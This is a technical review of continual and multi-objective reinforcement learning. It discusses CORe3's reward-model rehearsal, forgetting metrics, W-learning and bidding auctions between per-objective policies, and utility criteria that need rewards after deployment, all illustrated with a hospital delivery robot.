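Meta-training on the wrong tasks can be worse than no meta-training. Beck and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to search for goals along a semicircle. If the goals move to the opposite side, the learned search slows the agent down. They also cite experiments in which training from scratch gave higher returns than meta-learning, and others in which meta-learning was no better than joint training on tasks such as Atari games. Similarly, a robot trained only on rewards for speed and battery use might respond to complaints about noise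 by first trying several kinds of fast driving.

Chen et al. and Rachman et al. tested new weightings and new supply chains, but not new objectives. To test whether meta-learning helps with added objectives, researchers would have to leave one objective out of meta-training and introduce it afterwards. They would then compare the meta-policy with an ordinary policy trained with the old objectives weighted equally, giving both the same number of episodes to adapt.

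## Extending a trained agent without losing its earlier objectives

An operator who wants a quieter robot can resume its training with a noise reward. Training also changes the robot's features, so this works even if the existing features cannot express the new reward, as long as the sensors register whatever the noise depends on. But the same updates can overwrite what the robot had learned about saving its battery. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. According to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that keeps learning must acquire new behaviour (plasticity), retain old skills (stability), and stay within its limits on memory and computation as tasks accumulate (scalability).

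### Objectives that arrive one after another

Li, Chen and colleagues were the first to formalise this problem for agents with several objectives, in *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal*. Their agent faces a sequence of tasks, each with its own set of objectives. It receives rewards only for the current task's objectives, but it is scored on every objective it has met so far. The agent is told when the task changes, and users' preferences are represented as weighted sums of the objectives.

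Suppose the hospital robot first trains on speed and battery use. The battery gauge then breaks, and the robot trains on speed and noise. A user may later put half the weight on battery use and half on noise, although the robot never received both rewards for the same step. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that loses the sensor used to compute its reward for staying in the middle of the lane, while some passengers still expect it to stay there.

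If the gauge still works, the robot can collect all three rewards at every step, and the network only has to grow. This is the easier case, and it applies when an operator adds an objective to a working robot.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) argues that an agent should be scored on its average over all past tasks only if future tasks come from the same distribution. If the hospital installed charging plates in every corridor, for example, remembering how to save the battery would waste the robot's capacity. The argument is weaker for a safety objective, because the operator wants the robot to keep it even if it rarely matters.

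### How CORe3 grows the network

Li and colleagues propose CORe3, a preference-conditioned policy whose inputs and outputs can grow. A recurrent network processes the preference weights one at a time and condenses a list of any length into a fixed number of values. A shared network combines these values with the state and action to compute features. Each objective has its own output head, a small network that turns the features into a Q value for that objective.

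Adding noise as an objective therefore adds one head and leaves every other part the same shape, whereas an envelope network would have to change throughout. The robot is no quieter at first, because the new head is untrained and the recurrent network has never processed a list of three weights. But the new head can build on the existing features, which already contain much of what the robot has learned about corridors and corners.

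In each task, CORe3 goes through these steps:

1. It empties the replay buffer and adds a value head and a reward head for each objective it has not met before.
2. It draws random weights over all the objectives so far, acts on them, and stores each step with the rewards that the environment supplies.
3. It trains a reward model to predict those rewards from the state and action.
4. It takes stored steps, fills in the missing rewards with the model's predictions, and updates the value network.

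The last three steps repeat until the task ends. For tasks with continuous actions, CORe3 also trains a separate policy network with its own recurrent reader.

### Replacing lost rewards

While the battery gauge works, the reward model learns how much battery each action uses. Once the gauge has failed, a step might earn 0.8 for speed and −0.4 for noise, and the model might predict 0.3 for battery. The update then uses (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) as if the robot had measured all three. (A similar model could stand in for sensors that the robot lacks once it is in use.)

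Ordinary rehearsal stores old steps with their old rewards and mixes them into later training. CORe3 instead attaches old rewards to new steps, so it doesn't need to store a growing archive. Every step has a reward for every objective, which lets the agent learn trade-offs between objectives from different tasks. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates artificial old steps with a learned generator and a frozen copy of the earlier world model. It also gives the agent an extra reward for returning to states that the old model predicted well.

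How much can wrong predictions cost? Let δ be the largest error in any predicted reward. The error in a policy's value is then at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Training on predicted rewards might overrate the policy it picks by this much and underrate the best policy by as much, so the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most

2δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 1 / 0.01 = 100, so the loss is at most a tenth of that. A loss of 10 is modest for a policy with a return of 90 but serious for one with a return of 30.

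If only the battery reward is missing and a user gives it a weight of 0.2, the weighted reward is off by at most 0.01. By the same argument, the loss is at most 2.

The guarantee is harder to use than it appears from these numbers, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, while training reduces the average error on steps the robot has recorded. A robot that learns to be quiet may drive slowly in places where it used to hurry, and the model has to extrapolate its battery use there. A single error of 0.3 in one of those places would raise the limit from 10 to 60. The proof also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the predicted rewards, which a neural network may not do.

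The reward model can also forget earlier objectives. Li and colleagues write that, after the first task, training updates only the reward heads for current objectives, but their published algorithm also lists the shared encoder among the parameters to update. If the encoder changes, an old reward head, such as one for battery level, receives different features from those it was trained on, and its predictions may drift without gauge readings to correct them.

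### What CORe3 achieved

Li and colleagues built four benchmarks from existing tasks. The first is the fruit tree with six nutrients on which Yang and colleagues tested envelope Q-learning, and the second is a grid world with five goals. The third uses a simulated four-legged robot (Ant), and its objectives are to save energy and to move in each of four directions. The fourth uses a simulated hopping robot (Hopper), and its objectives are to save energy, move forward, move backward, jump high and stay low. Each benchmark has five tasks with two objectives each. Li and colleagues ran each method five times, training for 100,000 steps per task on the fruit tree and 500,000 per task on the others.

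Fine-tuning, the simplest baseline, is CORe3 without the reward model, so it trains only on objectives whose rewards are still available. CLEAR stores steps from all earlier tasks and trains on them again. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The last column below shows a version of CORe3 that still receives the true rewards. The figures are average hypervolumes over all objectives, scaled so that fine-tuning is 1.

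| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | EWC | CLEAR | CORe3 | CORe3 with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Grid world | 1.00 | 2.26 | 4.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.03 | 8.23 | 7.84 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.34 | 2.22 | 3.93 | 3.96 |

The paper's main claim is that CORe3 outperforms the best baseline, CLEAR, by 171%. Li and colleagues get this figure by subtracting percentages: CORe3's mean hypervolume is 293% above fine-tuning's, and CLEAR's is 122% above it. The difference is therefore 171 percentage points. The two means are 3.93 and 2.22 times fine-tuning's, so CORe3's hypervolume was about 1.77 times CLEAR's.

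Most of that lead comes from Hopper. Without it, the means are 2.50 and 2.28, and CORe3's advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.1. CLEAR's Hopper result also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 3.49 around a mean of 2.03. One run at about 8.3 and four at about 0.5 would produce those figures, which would mean CLEAR sometimes matched CORe3 but usually failed. Hypervolume in five dimensions also magnifies differences. A front that reached 32% further on each objective would have about four times the hypervolume, which is CORe3's lead over CLEAR on Hopper.

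The comparison with true rewards is more convincing. CORe3 did nearly as well as the version that used true rewards on three benchmarks and clearly worse only on Ant, so the reward model is a good substitute for the missing signals in these tasks. In a separate test on Hopper, an ensemble of five reward models worked about as well as ten and better than smaller ensembles.

None of the methods in the table trained on all the objectives together from the start, so the results do not show whether extending an old robot gives a better front than retraining it. The results also do not separate rewards that the old features could express from rewards that they could not. For Hopper, the reward for moving backward is roughly the forward reward with its sign flipped, but the reward for jumping high has no such simple relation to it. Objectives also recur, because five tasks with two objectives each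 draw ten times from a list of five or six, so the true reward for a lost objective often comes back.

All this is further training rather than adaptation from a few episodes. At ten decisions a second, 500,000 steps would take a robot about 14 hours of continuous driving. MIRACL's fine-tuning took 5,000 to 15,000 steps, but that was on supply chains, with no new objective added. The zero-shot test of MORL-FB by Chen and colleagues used no fine-tuning. CORe3 also draws its objective weights at random during training. A robot that trained this way on the ward would spend part of the night driving as if only speed mattered, so the training should be done in a simulator.

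One result suggests that CORe3 can start a new task well. Li and colleagues tested it on an Ant task that combined a familiar direction of movement with a new one. Near the start of that task, CORe3's front was already better than the final front of a policy trained from scratch. They credit this to general skills such as coordinating the joints. As with the meta-policies, any policy that can already walk would share some of this advantage.

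### Measuring what the agent forgets

Backward transfer measures how later training affects earlier tasks. Let α_n^j be the hypervolume on the objectives of task j after the agent has trained on task n. The relative change since the agent finished task j is

(α_n^j − α_j^j) / α_j^j

Backward transfer averages this change over all earlier tasks j, then over all later tasks n. Suppose the robot has a hypervolume of 50 on its first task, which falls to 40 after the second task and 30 after the third. Its hypervolume on the second task rises from 20 to 22 after the third. The change is −0.2 after the second task and −0.15 after the third, where it is the average of −0.4 and 0.1. Backward transfer is the average of −0.2 and −0.15, or −0.175, so the robot lost an average of 17.5% of its hypervolume on earlier tasks.

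| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | EWC | CLEAR | CORe3 | CORe3 with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Grid world | −0.44 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Ant | −0.27 | −0.35 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

CORe3 avoided forgetting on three of the four benchmarks and improved slightly on its earlier tasks. In the grid world, it forgot roughly as much as CLEAR did. In one case on Ant, after the reward for one direction of movement disappeared, the fine-tuned agent's performance in that direction fell by about half, while CORe3's kept improving.

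A backward transfer score near zero can also mean that the agent has stopped learning. In *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a larger fruit tree while the user's utility function changed 19 times. All four methods scored within 0.003 of zero. The agents had settled on one fruit under the first utility function and never switched, so they had nothing to forget. The score therefore needs to be read alongside how much the agent learned.

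The agents of Deschamps and colleagues keep the same objectives throughout, so their evidence covers only changes in preferences, including preferences that no weighted sum can express. Their method divides the range of possible returns into a grid, computes the user's average utility in each cell, and multiplies the network's parameters by these averages, which act as a mask. Similar preferences then use similar parts of one network of fixed size. In a four-room world, the final average utility over 100 sampled utility functions was 0.77, against 0.51 for the same learner without masks. Adding an objective would be difficult because, with ten divisions per objective, going from two objectives to three would increase the number of cells from 100 to 1,000 and change which parameters each cell controls.

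### Protecting parameters or behaviour

EWC did worse than plain fine-tuning on backward transfer in three of the four benchmarks, although its purpose is to prevent forgetting. It adds a penalty of the form

½ Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

where θ̃_k is the value of parameter k after the earlier task, and F_k estimates how strongly the agent's choices respond to that parameter. Such a penalty can preserve an old trade-off between speed and battery, but it contains no information about how to trade battery against noise.

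The penalties common in reinforcement learning for large models have another weakness. They keep the new policy close to the old one, but they measure closeness only on inputs from the current task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the inputs of the earlier task are what count. If rewards on that task span a range B and an answer has up to H tokens, the loss on the earlier task is at most

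B √(H D / 2)

where D is the average divergence per token between the old and new policies on old inputs. With B = 1, H = 100 and D = 0.0002, the loss is at most 0.1. For the robot, staying close to its old behaviour in quiet night corridors would guarantee nothing about its behaviour in the daytime rush.

Luo and colleagues found that vision-language models trained on five recent sets of problems, such as medical questions and financial charts, still forgot earlier tasks under standard reinforcement learning. They reduced the forgetting by penalising further changes to the parameters that had moved most during earlier tasks, which requires no data from those tasks.

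Other large models seem to forget very little. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained robot model on one manipulation task after another, with no special protection against forgetting. On three benchmarks, it finished with average success rates of 81, 93 and 90%, compared with 86, 96 and 91% for joint training on all the tasks. Forgetting never exceeded about one percentage point. EWC reached only 66% on the first benchmark because it restricted new learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to combining pretraining, learning from the model's own fresh attempts, and updating only a small set of added parameters. Removing any one of these increased forgetting significantly.

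Familiarity may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues argue that studies of vision-language models have underestimated forgetting by using datasets that are two to seven years older than the models and may have been in their pretraining data. Hu and colleagues' robots, which this criticism does not mention, already succeeded on more than half of their attempts before the new training began. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet quantified how forgetting depends on task similarity. An operator therefore has no formula for predicting how much battery skill an agent will lose during a week of noise training.

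Both studies used a single reward per task, and each of Hu and colleagues' tasks came with its own instruction, so a robot told to pick up a bowl never has to weigh that against an earlier task. An added noise objective, however, competes with speed and battery use in the same corridor. Preference weights help because the robot can keep its old behaviour when the weight on noise is zero and change it only for other weightings.

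### Reusing a fixed set of skills

Another way to protect old abilities is to freeze them and learn only how to combine them. Abdelfattah, Merrick and Hu (2023) did this with a simulated wheeled robot in *Intrinsically Motivated Hierarchical Policy Learning in Multi-objective Markov Decision Processes*. The robot first learned ten skills that designers had specified, including driving forward, turning quickly and backing away from obstacles. It then learned a policy that chooses among the skills instead of controlling the wheels directly.

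The first phase uses intrinsic motivation, in which the reward comes from learning progress instead of the task. A small network predicts how well the robot will perform each skill. Another learner picks which skill to practise next, and its reward is the improvement in those predictions. Practice therefore shifted towards the two hardest skills, and the robot performed every skill better than it did after practising at random.

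The same ten skills served three scenarios, each with two objectives: finding victims while avoiding fire, finding valuable treasure quickly, and gathering resources while avoiding enemies. Two standard methods that learn directly for each scenario did better than the skill-based method when objects stayed in place. The skill-based method did better when a quarter of the objects moved every 100 episodes, by an average of 57, 30 and 65% in total median reward.

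Those gains concern moving objects. The objectives changed only between scenarios, when a designer started the second phase by hand and the robot learned a new set of policies. Abdelfattah and colleagues did not test whether it could still perform an earlier scenario. The robot cannot forget its frozen skills, but they limit what it can learn. If none of the hospital robot's skills makes it accelerate gently, no combination of them will, however much weight the operator puts on reducing noise.

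### Problems that remain unsolved

In their survey, Meinert and colleagues accept that CORe3 can take on new objectives and retain old ones after their rewards disappear. They also note that the experiments covered only cases where the agent is told when the task changes, the environment resets after each episode, and users supply their own weights, which enter only through a weighted sum. CORe3's network gains new heads with every objective, so its size has no limit, but it grows slowly because a head is small compared with the whole policy that Shabadi's auction method adds.

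Tests at the end of each task can miss a temporary loss. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when new training begins and later recovers. Backward transfer, as Li and colleagues calculate it, would not detect this drop. Their learning curves are somewhat reassuring, because CORe3's performance on earlier Hopper tasks did not fall while it trained on later ones. A robot that learned while in use could still run down its battery during such a drop, even if its final score was unaffected.

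An agent that has kept a skill may also perform badly on an old objective because it does not know that the objective applies. CORe3 avoids this confusion because the agent receives weights that specify what the user wants. Meinert and colleagues aim for agents that notice changing conditions without such signals. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent combines this ability with all the others they consider desirable.

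The survey separates forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which earlier training gradually makes a network worse at learning anything new. Detecting this loss requires adding tasks progressively later in an agent's use and checking whether each takes longer to learn. CORe3's sequences stop after five tasks, but a hospital robot might receive ten or more objectives over years of service.

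## A separate policy for each objective

Modular agents avoid forgetting by giving each objective its own policy, which learns from that objective's reward. The operator adds an objective by adding a policy and drops one by removing its policy. The robot can still take only one action at a time, however, so it needs a rule for deciding which policy to follow at each moment. (*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) also uses several policies, but to cope with sharp changes in the best policy as preference weights vary.)

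### W-learning

*W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) proposed an early rule of this kind. Each policy is a Q-learner with its own reward. In every state x, policy i outputs its best action and a number W_i(x), and the robot takes the action with the highest W. In one illustration, a robot has one policy for finding food and another for hiding in its nest. The hiding policy always has a W of 9. The food policy has a W of 10 while the robot is empty-handed and 5 once it is carrying food, so the robot fetches food and takes it home, although neither policy learned to do both.

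W estimates how much a policy loses when the robot follows a different one. Suppose the battery policy suggests coasting, with an estimated value of 6, but the robot accelerates. If that step earns a battery reward of 1, the best value from the next state is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, the policy gets 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, a loss of 2.3. W_i(x) is a running average of these losses. The algorithm does not update the leader's W. A policy in control loses nothing, so updating its W would push it towards zero until another policy overtook it, and control would pass back and forth forever. In each state, control tends to end up with the policy that would lose most without it.

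In *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)*, Humphrys also considers collections of policies that change over time. Each policy learns its Q-values once, and only its W-values change as the competing policies change. A new policy can even use its own sensor. The hospital could therefore fit a microphone and train a noise policy on its readings, and the speed and battery policies would only have to relearn their W-values. Relearning still takes experience, so the robot would not balance the three objectives properly on its first night.

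Later versions use neural networks. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) adds a learned "decision value" to each objective's Q-network. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) gives each objective one network for Q-values and another for W-values, and uses them to balance a computer system's response time against its configuration cost.

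### Bidding for control

Shabadi and Mallik replace the W-value with a bid that each policy learns to make. Every τ steps, each policy proposes an action and submits a bid b between 0 and a maximum β. The highest bidder controls the robot for the next τ steps, with ties broken at random. A bid reduces the policy's own reward by ρb, where ρ is called the bid penalty. This deduction applies only to the winner under the winner-pays rule, and to every policy under the all-pay rule. When Shabadi and Mallik removed the penalty, all the policies overbid and performance fell, while a very large penalty discouraged them from bidding at all.

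The bidding interval τ keeps the robot from switching goals too often. Humphrys repeats an example from Marvin Minsky about an animal that finds food only in the north and water only in the south. As soon as the animal is a little less hungry, thirst takes over, and it starts the long walk south before eating enough. A robot with parcels for opposite ends of a hospital could waste a night in the same way. In Shabadi and Mallik's tests, intermediate intervals worked best, because long ones left too few chances to switch.

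All the policies train together with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change a policy. Each policy maximises its own reward minus its payments, so training is a game in which the policies compete for control. If the objectives are all of the same kind, such as reaching different places, the policies can share one network. Each policy receives details of its own target, such as the target's position and the time left before it expires, so the policies behave differently even though they share a network.

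Each copy also receives a summary of all the current targets. A small network turns each target's details into an embedding of 64 numbers, and the summary is a weighted sum of these embeddings. Each embedding's weight is its dot product with a learned "query" vector. This technique, called attention pooling, outputs 64 numbers whether there are eight targets or 14. CORe3 uses a recurrent network in a similar way for preference weights. To add a delivery address, the operator runs one more copy of the network, which needs no training or new parameters.

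### Which policy wins

A policy's control gain is the difference between its expected return if it wins control for the next interval and its expected return if it loses, before any payment. If the policy for a delivery to ward A has an expected return of 8 with control and 3 without it, its control gain is 5. If the policy that would otherwise win is about to drive past ward A anyway, the return without control might be 7, and the gain would be only 1.

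Suppose three policies have control gains of 5, 3 and 1, the bid penalty is 0.5 and the maximum bid is 12. Under winner-pays, bids are whole numbers. Shabadi and Mallik's theorem for this rule concerns pure Nash equilibria, in which each policy makes one definite bid and none could do better by changing its own bid alone. The policy with the largest gain wins in every such equilibrium if two conditions hold:

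- The maximum bid costs more than the largest gain. Here it costs 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is more than 5.
- The largest gain exceeds the next one by more than the cost of raising a bid by one. Here the difference is 2, and the cost is 0.5.

To see why, suppose the policy with a gain of 3 won instead. It would have to pay less than 3, so it could bid at most 5. The policy with a gain of 5 could then bid 6, pay 3 and net 2, so the original bids were not an equilibrium. Bids of 6, 5 and 0 are an equilibrium. The policy with a gain of 3 would have to bid 7 to be sure of winning, and would then pay 3.5 for something worth 3.

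Under all-pay, bids can be any real number up to the maximum, and in equilibrium they are partly random. The policy with a gain of 5 draws its bid evenly from the range 0 to 3/0.5 = 6. The policy with a gain of 3 bids 0 with probability (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4 and otherwise draws from the same range, and the last policy always bids 0. The first policy wins whenever the second bids 0 and half the time when it does not, so its chance of winning is

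0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

In general, the policy with the largest gain wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₁ and G₂ are the largest and second-largest gains. The bid penalty changes the size of the bids but not this probability. With gains of 5 and 4.9 the probability falls to 0.51, though it then makes little difference which of the two policies wins.

These theorems show which policy is likely to win a round of bidding, but they do not show that the agent as a whole behaves optimally. The auction compares the policies' gains but never adds them up. Suppose turning left is worth 5 to one policy and turning right is worth 3 to each of two others. Under winner-pays, the robot turns left, although turning right would be worth 6 in total.

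Shabadi and Mallik connect the auction to the scheduling rule "least slack time first" in one simple case, where targets stay still and travel times are certain. A target's slack is the time until its deadline minus the time needed to reach it, so a parcel due in 12 steps at a place 10 steps away has a slack of 2. If the bidding interval is 5, that parcel's policy has to win now or miss the deadline. When only one target is this urgent and the penalty for missing a deadline is large enough, the winner-pays auction selects it, as the rule would. The rule doesn't find the best order for visiting all the targets, which can require a lot of computation.

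The settings in the main experiment also appear to break the theorem's first condition. The maximum bid was 6 and the penalty was 0.1 per unit bid, so a policy could lose at most 0.6 by bidding, while reaching a target earned 50. Several urgent policies could all bid the maximum, and the winner would then be random. The theorem therefore explains the reasoning behind the design better than it predicts what the trained policies did.

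### Tests with cats and alien ships

In the main experiment, called Cat Feeder, a robot moves around a 30-by-30 grid and feeds wandering cats. Each cat is a separate objective that disappears after 200 steps. The robot earns 50 for reaching a cat in time and loses 50 otherwise. The score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed. The other two environments are the Atari games Assault and Air-Raid, in which each enemy is an objective.

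Shabadi and Mallik compared the auction with deep W-learning and with a single PPO policy that receives the total reward. An earlier version of their paper gives these averages over five runs, each taken at its best evaluation:

| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | 79.5 | 668 |
| Winner-pays auction | 51.2 | 664 |
| Single PPO policy (best version) | 22.2 | 430 |
| Deep W-learning | −2.3 | 311 |

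They suspect that the single policy did badly because a total reward makes it hard to learn which action earned which part of it. The problem with deep W-learning was that its W-values barely differed between policies, because a policy loses little reward from being ignored for a moment when episodes are long and all the cats are worth the same.

Bidding probably explains little of the improvement over the single policy in Assault. Most bids were 0, so random draws usually decided which policy had control. Enemies do not expire, so the order in which they were attacked mattered little, and the gain probably came from splitting up the rewards. In Cat Feeder, deadlines matter, and the policies used the full range of bids. Bidding clearly helped there, because the policies performed poorly when Shabadi and Mallik allowed only one bid level.

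The policies also needed little information about each other. When each one could observe only its own cat, the all-pay score fell from 79.5 to 69.7, but the winner-pays score rose from 51.2 to 67.2.

Shabadi and Mallik then took an agent trained with eight cats and added more, without retraining it. They recorded how often the robot fed the least-fed cat in each episode. This averaged 8.2 with 8 cats, 5.7 with 10, 5.9 with 12 and 4.1 with 14. Much of the drop is unavoidable, because the episodes stayed the same length. Dividing the robot's time among 14 cats instead of eight would by itself reduce 8.2 to about 4.7, so the agent coped well with the extra objectives.

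Unlike a change of preference weights, these are real additions during use, but they are the easy kind. Each new cat adds a reward that the trained network can already represent, because the network takes the cat's position and remaining time as inputs.

### Objectives of a different kind

A noise limit has no target position or expiry time, so a copy of the delivery policy would be useless for it. The operator would have to train a new policy, and the old policies would never have bid against anything like it. Shabadi and Mallik call this the main difficulty in mixing kinds of objective, since a policy that learned to compete with one kind of opponent may not cope with another. They also expect safety objectives to need priority in ties, which the basic auction breaks at random.

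The December 2026 version of their paper takes a step in this direction by adding a battery to the cat-feeding robot and a ninth policy that seeks out charging stations. The charging policy has its own network and some hand-written rules. It must bid 0 unless the battery is close to the minimum needed to reach a station, and its positive bids count as 2 higher when the battery is at or below half charge. The cats now have priorities from 1 to 4. The priorities of all completed requests add up to about 195 for the all-pay auction and 112 for a single PPO policy.

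The comparison favours the auction somewhat, because the single policy had no such rules and no extra reward for charging. The charging policy also competed with the feeding policies during training, so the experiment did not add a new kind of objective to a finished agent. There is also no guarantee that the battery will never run out.

The main scores in all these tests are sums of rewards or results, and no test changes the preference weights after training. Doubling the importance of one delivery would not automatically change its policy's bids, because the network learned them at the old reward scale. Even in training, priorities had a modest effect. The auction agent completed 20.2 requests of priority 4 and 17.5 of priority 1, a difference of 16 per cent for four times the reward, although it may have had time for most of both.

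### Compromises that no policy proposes

In W-learning and in the auction, the robot carries out one policy's proposal exactly. Suppose it can hurry, drive steadily or crawl along a corridor at night:

| Action | Value for speed | Value for quietness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drive steadily | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Crawl | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The speed policy proposes hurrying and the quietness policy proposes crawling. Neither proposes driving steadily, so the robot never does it, whatever the bids. Alternating between the two proposals would average (5, 5), which is worse on both objectives than the (7, 7) from driving steadily. Policies that train together might learn to propose milder actions if doing so led the other policies to bid less later, but they get no direct reward for it. The problem is smaller when objectives can naturally be pursued one at a time, as deliveries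 can, than when they all apply at every step, as speed and noise do.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid this by having each module report its value for every action. A central arbitrator adds up the values and takes the action with the highest total, which here is driving steadily. The overall policy is optimal for the summed reward if each module learns its values from the actions the whole agent goes on to take, but not if each module uses ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that the module itself will choose every later action.

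Adding values only makes sense if the modules' rewards are on comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten made the summing method settle at a lower score. The auction is also sensitive to scale. In the example with gains of 5, 3 and 1, multiplying the second policy's rewards by ten would raise its gain to 30, and it could then win with the maximum bid. An operator who adds a noise reward in decibels therefore has to decide how many decibels count as much as one second of delay.

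Simpkins and Isbell solve this with an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each state, using a separate reward for the agent's overall success. Its score did not fall when they rescaled the wolf module. But the arbitrator has to learn again when a module is added, someone has to write the overall reward, and the agent still follows one module's preferred action at a time, so it still would not be able to choose the steady pace.

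## When the agent still needs rewards after deployment

An agent needs rewards to learn, but its finished policy can usually run without them. The hospital robot could drive as before without the instruments that measure its rewards, as long as it kept the sensors its policy takes as input. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that this is often not true for users whose preferences are not weighted sums of the objectives. The policy may then need the rewards already received as input, in which case someone has to keep supplying rewards after the agent has stopped learning.

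### Averages and single episodes

A utility function u turns a vector of returns into one number, and a developer can apply it at two different points. If R is the return vector of one episode and E is the average over episodes, the two criteria are

u(E[R]), called scalarised expected returns (SER), and

E[u(R)], called expected scalarised returns (ESR).

The first uses the value of the average outcome. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company whose servers process many videos a day and which cares about average power use and delay. The second uses the average of each outcome's value, and their example is a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

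Suppose a user values a night's work by the lower of its speed and battery scores. The nightly coin toss between policies A (10, 2) and C (2, 9) is then worth 5.5 under SER but only 2 under ESR, while the weaker version of B (6, 5) is worth 5 under both. With a weighted sum, SER and ESR always give the same value, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

Mertens and colleagues also trained agents to assign three workers to three toxic tasks over a 30-day month. The agent trained on monthly outcomes rotated the workers and kept everyone's total near the limit. The agent trained on average returns protected two workers at the expense of the least experienced one. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the training criterion may not explain the whole difference.

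### Why past rewards can matter

Halfway through an episode, the final return is the reward accumulated so far, r_acc, plus whatever is still to come. A weighted sum splits into two parts:

w · (r_acc + future) = w · r_acc + w · future

The robot can no longer change the first part, so it can ignore that part. A minimum does not split this way. If the robot has accumulated (4, 0), only the second objective is worth pursuing, and if it has accumulated (0, 4), only the first is.

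The usual remedy is an augmented state, which adds r_acc to the ordinary state as an input to the policy. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, then replace each reward r with the change in utility that it causes:

u(r_acc + r) − u(r_acc)

If the utility is the minimum and the agent has accumulated (4, 0), a reward of (0, 4) raises the utility by 4, while another (4, 0) leaves it unchanged. Over an episode without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the final return, so ordinary single-reward methods can optimise the per-episode criterion by using them as rewards. Kim and colleagues note that the extra input is redundant if the utility is linear.

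The agent needs rewards after deployment because its utility is non-linear, regardless of how many objectives it has. Vamplew and Foale present this need as a difference between multi-objective and ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can also arise with a single reward. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a single-reward agent that should gather a set amount of a resource and no more. That agent also has to keep track of how much it has gathered.

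### An agent that cannot see its rewards

Vamplew and Foale's example has two steps and two objectives, and the utility of an episode is the smaller of its two returns. At the first step, the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and reaches the same state either way. At the second step, it chooses between rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4).

An agent that sees the first reward picks the opposite one and finishes with (4, 4), so it scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only the state has to guess, so half of its episodes end at (4, 4) and the other half at (8, 0) or (0, 8). It averages 2, even if it randomises the second choice.

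Supplying rewards is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the agent works in the digital environment it trained in. It is harder for robots whose training relied on motion capture, thermal cameras or variables inside a simulator. Vamplew and Foale also note that a policy may not need the extra input if every visit to a given state comes with the same accumulated reward, as in a fully deterministic environment, or if rewards arrive only at the end of an episode.

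In this example, a reward model like the one CORe3 uses for lost objectives would not make up for the missing signal. It would learn the average first reward and predict (2, 2) every time. An accumulated reward of (2, 2) never occurred in training, so the policy's choice might be arbitrary. Even a sensible choice would be wrong half the time, because the prediction contains no information about which reward occurred.

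Vamplew and Foale then add a different first action, which leads to a certain total of (3, 3). An agent that can observe its rewards should ignore this route because it can get 4, but an agent that can't should take it because 3 is better than an average of 2. The best policy is therefore different without rewards, and replacing the true rewards with predictions after training will not produce it. They conclude that developers who know that true rewards will be missing in use should train the agent with the reward model from the start. This works in the example because the original route now has a predicted total of (2, 6) or (6, 2), worth 2, so the agent chooses the certain 3.

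This advice can fail if the example changes slightly. Suppose the second step also offers (2, 2). The predicted total is then (4, 4), worth 4, but the true total is (6, 2) or (2, 6), worth 2. An agent trained entirely on predictions would choose this over the certain 3. Developers could avoid the mistake by giving the policy only predicted totals as inputs while scoring it with the true rewards, which are still available during training. Vamplew and Foale suggest related research that would borrow methods designed for learners with extra information only during training.

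The difficulty also arises only if the first reward is random and the state doesn't reveal it. If the robot's recorded state and action determine how much noise it makes, an accurate model reproduces the true total, so the robot doesn't need a microphone.

Predictions suit the average criterion better. In the original example, an agent that sees no rewards can toss a coin at the second step and get an average return of (4, 4), which is worth 4 under that criterion. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) explain that when rewards are random, an agent trained on average returns should track the sum of expected rewards instead of the actual ones.

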